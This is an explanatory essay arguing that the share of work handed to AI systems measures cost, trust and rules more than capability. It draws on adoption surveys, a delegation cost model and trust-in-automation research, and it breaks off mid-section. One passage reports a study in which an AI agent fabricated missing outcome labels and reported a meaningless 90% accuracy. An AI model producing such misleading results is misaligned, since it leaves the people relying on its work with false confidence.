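# Why the Share of Work Handed to AI Is a Poor Measure of What AI Can Do

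## What the delegated share is and why it is read as a sign of capability

The delegated share is the fraction of a defined body of work that people hand to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Companies, statistical offices and journalists publish many such figures, and readers often take a high or rising share as evidence that the systems have become more able. A much-quoted case comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 in *Cloud Next '26* (2026) that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. In October 2024 he had put the share at more than a quarter, according to Fortune (2024). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) presented the three figures as a fast trajectory, though its writer added that Pichai's claims about time saved were "pretty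 impossible to fact-check".

In that sentence, Pichai reported where the text of Google's new code came from and that an engineer signed it off. He did not say how many AI drafts the engineers threw away, how long they spent checking the rest, whether the code was hard or routine, how well it ran afterwards, or how Google counts a passage that an AI system drafted and an engineer then rewrote. He was also writing to promote Google Cloud, which sells AI tools to other companies.

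"New code" can also include code that nobody would have written without AI, which makes the share harder to interpret. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and an AI tool then adds 300 lines a day of automatic tests that nobody would otherwise have written. AI now produces 75% of the new code, although the engineers still write all 100 of their lines. The share would also be 75% if the tool had instead taken over 75 of the original 100 lines, but that would show that it can do most of the team's old job rather than just write tests.

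### The terms, with one example

*Delegation* means having an AI system do a task, whether or not a person checks the result. For example, a café owner receives 200 supplier invoices a month and has an AI system that can enter them in her accounts. She gives it 120 and enters the other 80 herself. Her *delegated share* is 60% by number of invoices, but it might be 20% by value, because she keeps the largest ones.

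*Capability*, or competence, is what a system can do when it has the task, the tools and a fair chance. With clean scans and the suppliers' price lists, the café's system can process every invoice. *Reliability* is how often it does that kind of task correctly under real conditions, including when invoices arrive as photographs of creased paper. If it gets 95 in 100 invoices right under those conditions, its reliability is 95%.

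*Trust* is what the owner believes about the system's reliability and conduct, which may be wrong. She may think it gets 99 in 100 invoices right because no supplier has complained, or 80 because she remembers one bad week. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system actually does the task correctly and stays within what she authorised it to do. If she authorised it only to enter invoices and it also pays one, it is less trustworthy, even if it pays the right supplier the right amount.

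All of this concerns one system, whereas *aggregate capability* is what all deployed AI systems can accomplish together. The café's system, the dairy's billing system and the bank's fraud checker might together settle a disputed delivery with no person involved, which none of them could do alone. They might also keep sending each other queries without settling it. Testing the café's system on its own would not show which would happen.

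Suppose the owner then reads in a newspaper that a similar system paid a fraudster, and she takes back 80 of the invoices. Her delegated share drops from 60% to 20%, although the software has not changed.

### A share of what

Published figures differ first in what they count. The best-known American series comes from the Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the answers. Ramp, a corporate-card company, uses spending records, and its index, described in FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), counts businesses that pay an AI company. Gallup polls employees, and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) gives the results. For code, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports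 Google's figure for its AI-generated code and a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes code-checking software.

| What is counted | Period | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI | September 2026 | more than half | FRED Blog |
| US workers who use AI in their role at all | second quarter of 2026 | 52% | Kemp |
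| US workers who use AI daily | second quarter of 2026 | 15% | Kemp |
| New code at Google that AI generated | April 2026 | 75% | Pichai |
| Code by Sonar's respondents that AI generated or significantly assisted | 2025 | 42% | EconoTimes |

Only the two code figures are shares of work. The others are adoption rates, which are shares of firms or people. Each firm or worker counts once, whether they have handed over most of their paperwork or a single email. Gallup's threshold for "use" is very low. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026), the previous quarter's report, counts anyone who uses AI in their role at least a few times a year. By that definition, someone who has asked a chatbot to reword three emails since January is part of the 52%. A writer can make AI look ubiquitous by quoting that number or marginal by quoting the 15% from the same survey.

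Counting firms also gives a bakery with four staff the same weight as a bank. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workforce. They are also the heaviest users of AI. For late 2025, Allen compares three surveys, in which 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that had adopted AI. He thinks the biggest reason these figures differ is probably that the surveys use different units of analysis, and therefore different samples.

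*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a later Census Bureau working paper, suggests that weighting by employment explains only part of the 60-point gap between the Census figure and the 78%. It weighted the Census answers by employment, for almost the same months, and the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the gap. Allen's other possible explanations for the rest are the wording of the questions, how much AI use a respondent thinks worth reporting, who in the firm answers, and pressure on senior leaders to say that they are using AI.

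Wording alone can change a figure considerably. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Reported use almost doubled between surveys, according to the trade outlet TechInformed. By Allen's figures, the reported rate rose by 159% among manufacturers and by 47% in professional services, so anyone comparing industries across the change could mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in manufacturers' use of AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recounts how an executive order led the Bureau to change the question again in October 2026, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with AI mentioned as the former name. The series barely moved after this change. Kent Applied puts it at 24.2% in the first survey with the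 new wording and 25.0% in the next, which covered the two weeks to 1 November.

The Census series is much more useful over periods when its wording stayed the same. It rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The earlier part of that rise agrees with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which gives 17% to 20% for December to May. The practice of using AI for at least one thing really did spread.

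The Ramp index is about twice the Census rate, even though it leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, and both omissions should lower it. Either Ramp's customers differ from American firms in general, or many firms that pay for AI tell the Census Bureau that they do not use it. The first explanation seems more likely, though both could be true.

How much people use AI is a separate question from whether they use it, and the figures for it are lower. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives' own use averaged 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a forty-hour week. Hours don't measure the share of work handed over either, because ten minutes spent instructing a system may delegate a day's labour or produce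 nothing usable. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of alumni of its small-business programme, in which 86% of businesses used AI and 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Those alumni are not a national sample, but both figures come from the same group answering the same questionnaire.

Much of this use is assistance rather than delegation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of the users rely on AI solely to augment tasks, meaning that it helps a person who still does the work, and that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Sonar's survey also includes assistance, since it counts code that AI merely "assisted". Its definition is looser than Google's, yet its figure is lower. The two figures describe different programmers at different dates, and Sonar's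 respondents were estimating.

The last kind of indicator counts the actions AI systems take. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and each time it opens a file, runs a program or queries a database, it makes a "tool call". Developers can log these calls automatically, as they can log tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Pichai reported in April 2026 that Google's models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect to them directly, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. There is no natural total to divide such a count by, because nobody records comparable human actions, such as how many files a bookkeeper opens. The count can also fall when agents improve. If an agent that opens forty files to correct one date is replaced by one that goes straight to the right file, the number of calls drops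 from forty to one.

### Why people use it as a proxy all the same

A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of another that is harder to measure. Capability is hard to measure, and the usual tool for it, the benchmark, has known faults. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the score can no longer separate a good model from a better one, which researchers call saturation. Someone then has to build a harder test, and its scores can't be compared directly with scores on the old one.

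Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes work difficult. Their designers favour tasks whose answers a program can check, so a benchmark for the café's system would consist of 200 legible invoices and an answer key. It would probably not include a supplier that changes its name mid-year or a credit note that refers to a phone call.

A decision to delegate reflects all of that. The owner has seen her invoices, knows her suppliers, and overpays the dairy if the system misreads a decimal point. Economists have long treated such choices as evidence of what people value, which they call revealed preference. They consider these choices better evidence than interview answers because people must live with the results. The total of such choices across a million firms reflects far more knowledge of local conditions than any test designer has, and it is easy to collect. AI developers publish shares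 of this kind for their own research, and investors interpret revenue in much the same way.

This is a serious argument, but it assumes that whoever delegates can notice the system's errors, bears the consequences, and is free to decide otherwise. The café owner comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. An engineer does not if her employer expects everyone to use AI and her mistakes will only be discovered two years later, by another team. Yet her code counts the same as anyone else's in statistics like Google's.

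Even Pichai has since dismissed his number, calling it "like meaningless" in an October 2026 podcast interview that Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* relays. He objected that AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's people touch, so it is no longer useful to separate AI's code from the engineers' code. In other words, the delegated share saturates at 100%, although people turn to it partly because benchmarks saturate.

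The figures he offered instead are closer to reliability. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI model, engineers submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer of them. Reversals are a better clue to competence than who or what wrote the code, because a reversal is a sign that somebody found a fault. But as Mint points out, this before-and-after comparison does not establish how much of the change is due to AI. Four weeks is also a short time for faults to come to light, especially in code from the fourth week.

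The delegated share reflects cost and trust as well as competence. It can overstate capability because people hand over work that AI does badly, and understate it because they keep work that AI could do well. The size of these errors changes over time, so the share can rise or fall without a matching change in capability, even when the unit and the wording stay the same.

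## How a decision to delegate combines competence, cost and trust

Suppose a bookkeeping firm does 100 jobs a month for the café and its neighbours, such as reconciling a supplier's statement or preparing a tax return. For each job, the manager can use a bookkeeper or an AI system. A bookkeeper's time costs *w* per job. The AI system costs *k* per job, which covers running it and having somebody check its work. Some errors will get past the check, and each costs the firm *L* on average in refunds, penalties and time spent on corrections.

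If the manager believes that the system will do a job correctly with probability *b*, she expects errors to cost (1 − *b*)*L* on that job. She delegates it if the law and the firm's own rules permit her to, and if

*k* + (1 − *b*)*L* < *w*.

This condition does not include the system's true reliability, because the manager can act only on what she believes about it. The true reliability determines how many errors the firm later pays for.

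In terms of errors, she delegates when the error rate she expects, 1 − *b*, is below (*w* − *k*)/*L*. This is the *tolerated error rate*, below which delegating a job costs less than having a person do it. If a bookkeeper costs $60, the AI system $20 and an error $200, the tolerated error rate is 40/200, or 20%, because saving $40 on each of five jobs covers one $200 error. For a tax return at the same prices, but on which an error would cost $20,000, the tolerated error rate is 0.2%, or one in 500. A system that gets 95% of both kinds of job right would therefore be given the ordinary jobs but none of the tax returns.

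Researchers have derived similar thresholds for other choices. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) assume that people use a language model wherever they believe its chance of being right exceeds a cut-off set by the harm of a mistake. The cut-off is 50% if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much. In *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), the choice is between an AI agent and a chat assistant. The agent's reliability has to exceed the assistant's by at least the extra cost of using the agent divided by the cost of a failure.

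That second formula includes the reliability of the alternative, whereas the bookkeeping example assumes that bookkeepers never make mistakes. If they get 5% of jobs wrong, the tolerated error rate rises from 20% to 25%. Higher stakes also don't always count against AI under this formula. If the system does a job more reliably than a bookkeeper, a larger *L* is a reason to delegate it.

The two parts of *k* can change independently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long errors take to show. Suppose $5 of the firm's $20 goes on running the system and $15 on checking. Even a free system would only bring *k* down to $15. To lower *k* further, the firm has to check less, and then more errors reach clients and the average error costs more.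 If the firm stopped checking, *k* would fall to $5, and the tolerated error rate would stay at 20% only if *L* rose to $275. If *L* stayed below $275, the firm would save money by delegating more jobs without checking any.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses both whether to delegate and how hard to check the result. For a given kind of task, she always does the work by hand, delegates it and checks it, or delegates it without checking. A tiny difference in her ability to spot errors can move her from one of these choices to another, so the amount of delegated work can jump even when the AI system has not changed.

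### A worked example

Suppose the system's true reliability is spread evenly across jobs from 0.5 to 1, and the manager judges it accurately for each job. She delegates the 40% of jobs with a reliability above 0.8. The error rates on these jobs are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, so they average 10%. A delegated job then costs an average of $20 plus 10% of $200, or $40, and the firm saves an average of $20 on each of 40 jobs.

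The table changes one thing at a time from this starting point.

| Change | Delegated share | Average error rate on delegated jobs | Saving per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | $800 |
| Running and checking cost falls to $10 | 50% | 12.5% | $1,250 |
| Reliability improves to an even spread from 0.6 to 1 | 50% | 10% | $1,000 |
| Manager overrates the AI by 5 points | 50% | 12.5% | $750 |
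| Loss from an error doubles to $400 | 20% | 5% | $400 |
| Law bars half the jobs at random | 20% | 10% | $400 |

Three changes raise the share from 40% to 50%, and only one is an improvement in the AI. When *k* falls to $10, the tolerated error rate rises to 25%, and jobs with a reliability between 0.75 and 0.8 become worth delegating. When the manager overrates the system by 5 points, she delegates the same extra jobs because she mistakes a reliability of 0.76 for 0.81. When the system itself improves, her cut-off stays at 0.8 but more jobs meet it.

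The error rate on delegated jobs distinguishes the capability gain from the other two. It stays at 10% after the gain, because the manager is as strict as before, but rises to 12.5% when she accepts weaker work. A firm that tracked only this rate would therefore see no sign that its system had improved.

The price cut and the overrating produce the same share of delegated work and the same error rate, so telling them apart requires the firm's accounts. A job with a reliability of 0.76 costs an average of $48 in errors. With *k* at $10, the total is $58, which is less than the bookkeeper's $60. With *k* at $20, it is $68, and the firm loses $8 by delegating. The ten extra jobs that the overconfident manager hands over lose an average of $5 each. This over-delegation reduces the firm's savings from $800 to $750.

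The last two rows could mislead someone in the opposite direction, because the share halves in both although the system is just as reliable as before. The share can also stay the same when the system improves. For example, it stays at 40% if reliability improves to the 0.6-to-1 spread while the loss from an error rises from $200 to $250.

So far the manager has borne the full cost of errors. Now suppose a bookkeeper makes the decision instead, keeps all the time she saves, and bears only $100 of each $200 loss. She tolerates an error rate of up to 40%, so she delegates 80% of the jobs, with an average error rate of 20%. Each delegated job costs the firm $20 plus an average of $40 in losses from errors, which is what it would have cost by hand, so the firm saves nothing by delegating.

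Huang and colleagues call this kind of choice rational over-delegation, because the worker hasn't misjudged anything. In their model, a better AI system can leave an employer worse off. Workers who are poor at checking may switch from doing the task themselves to delegating it unchecked once the system is good enough to suit them, even while it is still less reliable than they are. When that happens, the delegated share rises along with the system's capability, but the quality of the work falls.

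### One observed number and several unknowns

The share of work delegated to AI does not identify the AI's capability in the statistical sense, because the same share is consistent with many levels of capability. The share depends on how reliable the system is across jobs, how reliable people believe it is, what it costs to run the system and check its work, what an error costs, what it costs to have a person do the work, and which jobs the rules allow. One number cannot determine all of these, just as a room's area does not determine its width.

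The average error rate on delegated jobs helps an analyst interpret the share delegated, but only with assumptions. In the worked example, reliability is spread evenly up to 1, so the average error rate on delegated jobs is half the gap between the manager's cut-off and 1. An average of 12.5% puts the cut-off at 0.75. If the manager delegates half the jobs, the range from 0.75 to 1 must be half of the full range, so the full range starts at 0.5, as it did before. An analyst with both numbers could correctly conclude that the system had not improved, but could not tell whether the cut-off had dropped because AI got cheaper or because the manager had become overconfident.

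The same calculation goes badly wrong if the analyst does not know about a rule. Suppose the law bars half the jobs from being delegated, so the share delegated is 20%, with an average error rate of 10% on those jobs. She infers a cut-off of 0.8, assumes that the top 0.2 is a fifth of the range, and concludes that reliability runs from 0 to 1. This would make the system useless at some jobs and right on only half of them on average, when it still gets 75% right.

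Huang and colleagues show how much data it takes to recover these quantities for even one person. They use a set of diagnoses in which clinicians worked with and without AI, and in which the AI also worked alone. One clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and the AI got 14, while the clinician with the AI's help got 15 and took about a third less time. In their model, a delegated case comes out right if the AI is right at first, or if the clinician catches its error and then does the case correctly herself:

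success with AI = *p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*_w

Here *p*ₐ and *p*_w are the success rates of the AI and the clinician alone, and *φ* is the chance that she catches an error. Putting in 14, 15 and 17 out of 38 gives a *φ* of about 9%. That estimate rests on a single case, the difference between 14 and 15, and Huang and colleagues present the calculation as a way to connect data to their model, not as a test of it. Even so, the calculation required results for the AI alone, the clinician alone and the two together. A log of the clinician's AI use would have shown a delegated share of 100% in the assisted sessions, but not that she did slightly better without the AI.

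### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, examined *b* in cockpits, ships and factories long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) set out four terms that are still in use.

*Use* is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. *Disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance.

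Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. For the bookkeeping firm, misuse often means that *b* is above true reliability, which leads to over-delegation. Disuse often means that *b* is below true reliability, which leads to under-delegation, where the firm keeps back jobs that would have been worth delegating.

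Abuse differs because the people who do the work may judge the system correctly but have no say in whether to use it. If the firm's owner orders that all 100 jobs go to the AI system, nobody applies the delegation condition. The share is 100% and the average error rate is 25%. Each job costs $70 instead of $60, so the firm loses $1,000 a month.

Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose an alarm detects every fault and sounds wrongly in 1% of normal checks. If there is one real fault in 10,000 checks, the operators hear about 101 alarms, of which 100 are false. They will probably start to ignore the alarm, even though it gives the right result in 99% of checks, because they judge it by the times it sounds.

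### Trust that matches reliability

Lee and See define trust as an attitude towards an agent that a person depends on in an uncertain situation. It rests on beliefs, and it guides behaviour without fully determining it. They call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do, *overtrust* when it exceeds that level, and *distrust* when it falls below it.

Trust that is right on average can still lead to poor delegation. Lee and See also consider *resolution*, how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, whether it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. If the manager in the worked example knows that the system gets 75% of all jobs right but cannot tell the easy ones from the hard ones, she rates every job at 0.75. That is correct on average but below her cut-off of 0.8, so she delegates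 nothing. If she rated every job at 0.81, she would delegate everything. A 6-point change in her estimate would move the share from 0 to 100%, although delegating 40% would be best in both cases.

A person whose trust in AI is well calibrated may still keep a task. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. Other people value having written something themselves, or find the task personally meaningful. The model can include effort in *k* and represent attachment to the task as a discount on *w*, since doing the work is worth something to the person. But neither fits the model well, and nobody publishes figures for either.

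People who hold the same belief about a system can also disagree about whether to give it a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, its public record of reliability, from trust, the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular context. Trust in this sense is closer to the cut-off in the worked example than to *b*. Under either definition of trust, an agent with an excellent record may not get a high-stakes job.

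The yes-or-no form of the condition is a simplification too. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) summarises research showing that clinicians adopt some components of an AI treatment recommendation and reject or defer others. The condition can still apply to each component, with its own *k*, *b*, *L* and *w*, if the task divides cleanly. The delegated share then depends on how finely one divides the task before counting.

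### Whether trust merely follows competence

A critic might accept all this but argue that *b* is not a separate influence, because people try a system, see how well it does and adjust until *b* matches its true reliability. If so, we could remove the row for overrating from the table. Price, losses and law would still affect the delegated share, so it would remain a poor measure of capability, though with one fewer source of error.

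There is good evidence for part of this. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which factors such as a system's reliability predicted trust better than human or environmental factors did. Lee and See describe experiments with simulated industrial plants in which operators' trust fell after faults and later recovered. An equation that tracked trust over time explained 60% to 86% of the variance in how much the operators relied on the automation. The operators got fast and plentiful feedback because they could watch the plant respond.

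Even with feedback, people are slow to adjust their estimates of an AI's accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy in each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, each task had ten trials, in which participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as fast as probability theory prescribes. Their decisions to rely on the AI depended mainly on these estimates rather than on its actual accuracy.

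A lag like this can distort the share. Suppose the system's reliability across the bookkeeping firm's jobs was spread from 0.5 to 1 and improves to a spread from 0.6 to 1, with the jobs ranked in the same order. If the manager's beliefs have moved only halfway to the new values, she delegates about 44% of the jobs instead of the 50% she would delegate if her beliefs were accurate. Her beliefs would catch up if the system then stayed the same for long enough, but they may always be out of date if a supplier keeps replacing it.

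Biswas and colleagues also found that participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. When participants ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in another. In the older plant experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in other, independent controllers. One plausible reason for the difference is that a plant has visibly separate machines, whereas a general-purpose AI system looks the same in every task.

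People's trust in a system depends on the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which people lowered their estimate of a system's accuracy more after it failed at something they considered easy. People could therefore trust two systems differently even if each fails 5 times in 100, if one fails at sums and the other at tax law.

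Feedback can also stop. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a system they do not trust, and so learn little about what it can do. They also report that when automation begins badly and improves, people trust and rely on it less after the improvement. The manager at the bookkeeping firm gets no new evidence of how well the system would do the jobs she keeps from it, so she can go on underrating it on those jobs for years. Overtrust should be easier to correct, because each error on a delegated job is a chance to learn. But people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so they will miss some of those errors.

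Trust that comes from reputation, fluency or marketing is much less closely tied to competence. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. They also cite one in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had high trust in that purpose from the start. A product page also describes what a system is for, but neither experiment tested advertising.

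Fluency has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate from a language model's explanation whether its answer was correct. Longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, have since been superseded, but the finding concerns readers more than models. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, but lack of expertise is also why many people delegate work.

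Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, tested a newer system on professional work. Twenty designers, product managers, engineers and data scientists each had 30 minutes to use the same AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. On its own, the agent made up this information from the same variables it then used to predict it, so its reported accuracy of around 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this fault.

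Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and more satisfied, but their work was no better. Since everyone had the same agent and the same task, differences in AI capability cannot explain why some delegated more than others. Participants' stated willingness to delegate beforehand was only weakly related to how involved they remained, so a survey question about trust is also a poor substitute for *b*. Because the study had only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

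People may trust a more capable system on questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may assume it can also solve single-variable ones, and so get more wrong answers from it than from the first. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two imperfect models if one correctly answers every question that the other does.

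They also collected almost 19,000 judgements of how seeing one answer changes people's expectations about another question, and used these to estimate where people would deploy eight models. GPT-4 ranked first when mistakes mattered little and last, by a small margin, when people required 99% confidence. The ranking came from a statistical model of survey answers rather than from real delegation. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the proof does not depend on them.

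The critic is therefore closest to right about work where the person who delegated it learns of errors quickly, as with the café's invoices. If the system makes a mistake in a tax return, the bookkeeping firm may not find out for two years. Until then, the manager's trust depends on how professional the return looked and what other firms say about the software.

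## Price, convenience and pressure to use AI

A firm can also change how much work it gives AI without changing its view of how good the system is. The price may drop, a supplier may build the tool into software the staff already use, or head office may tell them to use it.

### The price of running a model

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token. Published estimates of how fast the price per token is falling range from 7% to 900-fold a year, mostly because they track different things.

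The 7% figure is for individual models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices, most of them from archived web pages, and found that a given model's price hardly moved between January 2025 and July 2026. But new models came out at prices close to those of the models they outperformed. After adjusting for quality with a capability score based on benchmarks, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). The average list price rose slightly, so the decline came entirely from better models, and none of it came after January 2026.

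The much larger figures come from tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a five- to tenfold drop a year. Epoch AI cautions in another article that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but seem more brittle overall.

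A firm that stays with one model sees little change in its price, while a firm that needs only last year's level of competence can get it for much less by switching to a newer, cheaper model. The second firm may then find more jobs worth delegating, even though its new system is no more capable than the old one. Businesses seem to be switching. Fortune (2026) cites Ramp data showing that the effective price American businesses paid per million tokens fell about 41%, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by early September. The most advanced models' share of usage fell from roughly 53% in early August to 45% a month later.

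Firms want finished jobs, and a job can cost more even when tokens get cheaper, because an agent can use far more tokens per job than a chatbot. Constantin (2026) writes in *Tokenminimizing* that agents, which call a model repeatedly, tripled companies' AI bills even as token prices collapsed. If the price of a token halves but a job takes four times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much to run.

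Researchers disagree about whether the price per completed task is falling too. Zhu reports that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, in *The plunging price of thought* (2026), estimated that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell about 24-fold a year on one benchmark and threefold on another.

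Zhu's data do not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted cost per task. But they rest on one measurement of each model's token use, from July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu accepts that the data cannot test the 13-fold estimate, and has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version. The evidence for a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence against one, although it comes from benchmark tasks rather than office work.

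Even a steep fall in price might have little effect on the delegated share. In the bookkeeping example, the AI system cost $20 per job: $5 to run it and $15 to check its work. If the running cost fell by 40%, to $3, the tolerated error rate would rise from 20% to 21%, and the share from 40% to 42%. If the system cost nothing to run, the share would still be only 45%.

### Setting up and checking

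In *Beyond AI Exposure*, published in January 2024, Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, firms would find it worthwhile to use computer vision, software that interprets images, to automate only 23% of the visual work in American jobs, measured by the wages paid for it. One of their examples was a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of food. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain the system.

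That estimate is out of date because it comes from a time when a firm usually had to adapt a vision system to each task. The cost of adapting a system varies widely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) measures the complexity of more than 420 visual tasks by the number of separate judgements each task requires and the number of possible answers to each judgement. Sorting animals by species may take one judgement with 500 possible answers, while another task may take 20 judgements with two possible answers each. These measurements are rough because they began as estimates by ChatGPT.

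A set-up cost matters less to a firm with more work to spread it over. The bookkeeping firm saves $800 a month by delegating 40 of its 100 jobs. If the system costs $30,000 to set up and lasts three years, the firm would save only $28,800 in that time, so it should not buy the system. A firm with 1,000 such jobs a month would save $8,000 a month and recover the cost in under four months. The delegated share would be 0% at the first firm and 40% at the second, even though the system and the kind of work are the same.

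Ready-made chatbots have reduced this advantage of size. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that large Danish firms were no more likely than small ones to encourage their staff to use chatbots, perhaps because the fixed costs are so low. But firms still have to give a chatbot information. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in September 2025 that business customers tended to give it long inputs for complex tasks. To draft a sales strategy for a major client, for example, a model may need information that only the account managers have. A firm may have to spend more on collecting and organising this information than on the model.

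Checking AI output also takes work. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers to describe the new tasks that chatbots had created for them. Reviewing AI output and dealing with ethics and compliance made up 35% of the AI-related tasks, and fitting the tools into the workplace made up another 26%. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A school that counted only its teachers' own use of AI would miss this extra work.

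### Free tools, flat rates and defaults

If the bookkeeping firm pays a flat monthly subscription, an extra job adds nothing to the bill, so the manager ignores the $5 running cost and delegates 45% of the jobs. If the supplier then starts charging per token, she goes back to 40%. According to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), AI suppliers have been switching from flat fees to per-token charges, and companies are starting to feel the cost of wasteful use.

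A tool can also be free to the employee but not to the company. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) describes research by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which spoke to more than 50 corporate customers. Some workers use Microsoft 365 Copilot for early drafts because it does not count against their token budgets, and save Claude or Codex for more demanding work. A count of drafts by product would make Copilot look like the better drafting tool, even though people may have chosen it only because it was free to them. Their use of Claude and Codex for harder tasks is better evidence of how capable they think the tools are.

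Many people use whichever model appears when they open the program. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain complains that many users default to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, even for writing emails. IBTimes UK reports that some companies have responded by making a cheaper model the default, so that employees have to select the premium one. This can move a lot of work from one model to another without anybody comparing their results. Built-in access can also increase the total amount of work people give to AI. If an email program has a button that drafts a reply, the user no longer has to copy the message into a chatbot. That small saving may be enough to make them use AI for a two-line reply.

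### Encouragement from employers

Danish surveys give the most detailed evidence on how much employers affect AI use. In late 2023 and late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to invite 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. About 25,000 people completed each survey. The researchers compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation whose employers had taken different approaches to AI. The table gives the results for 2024.

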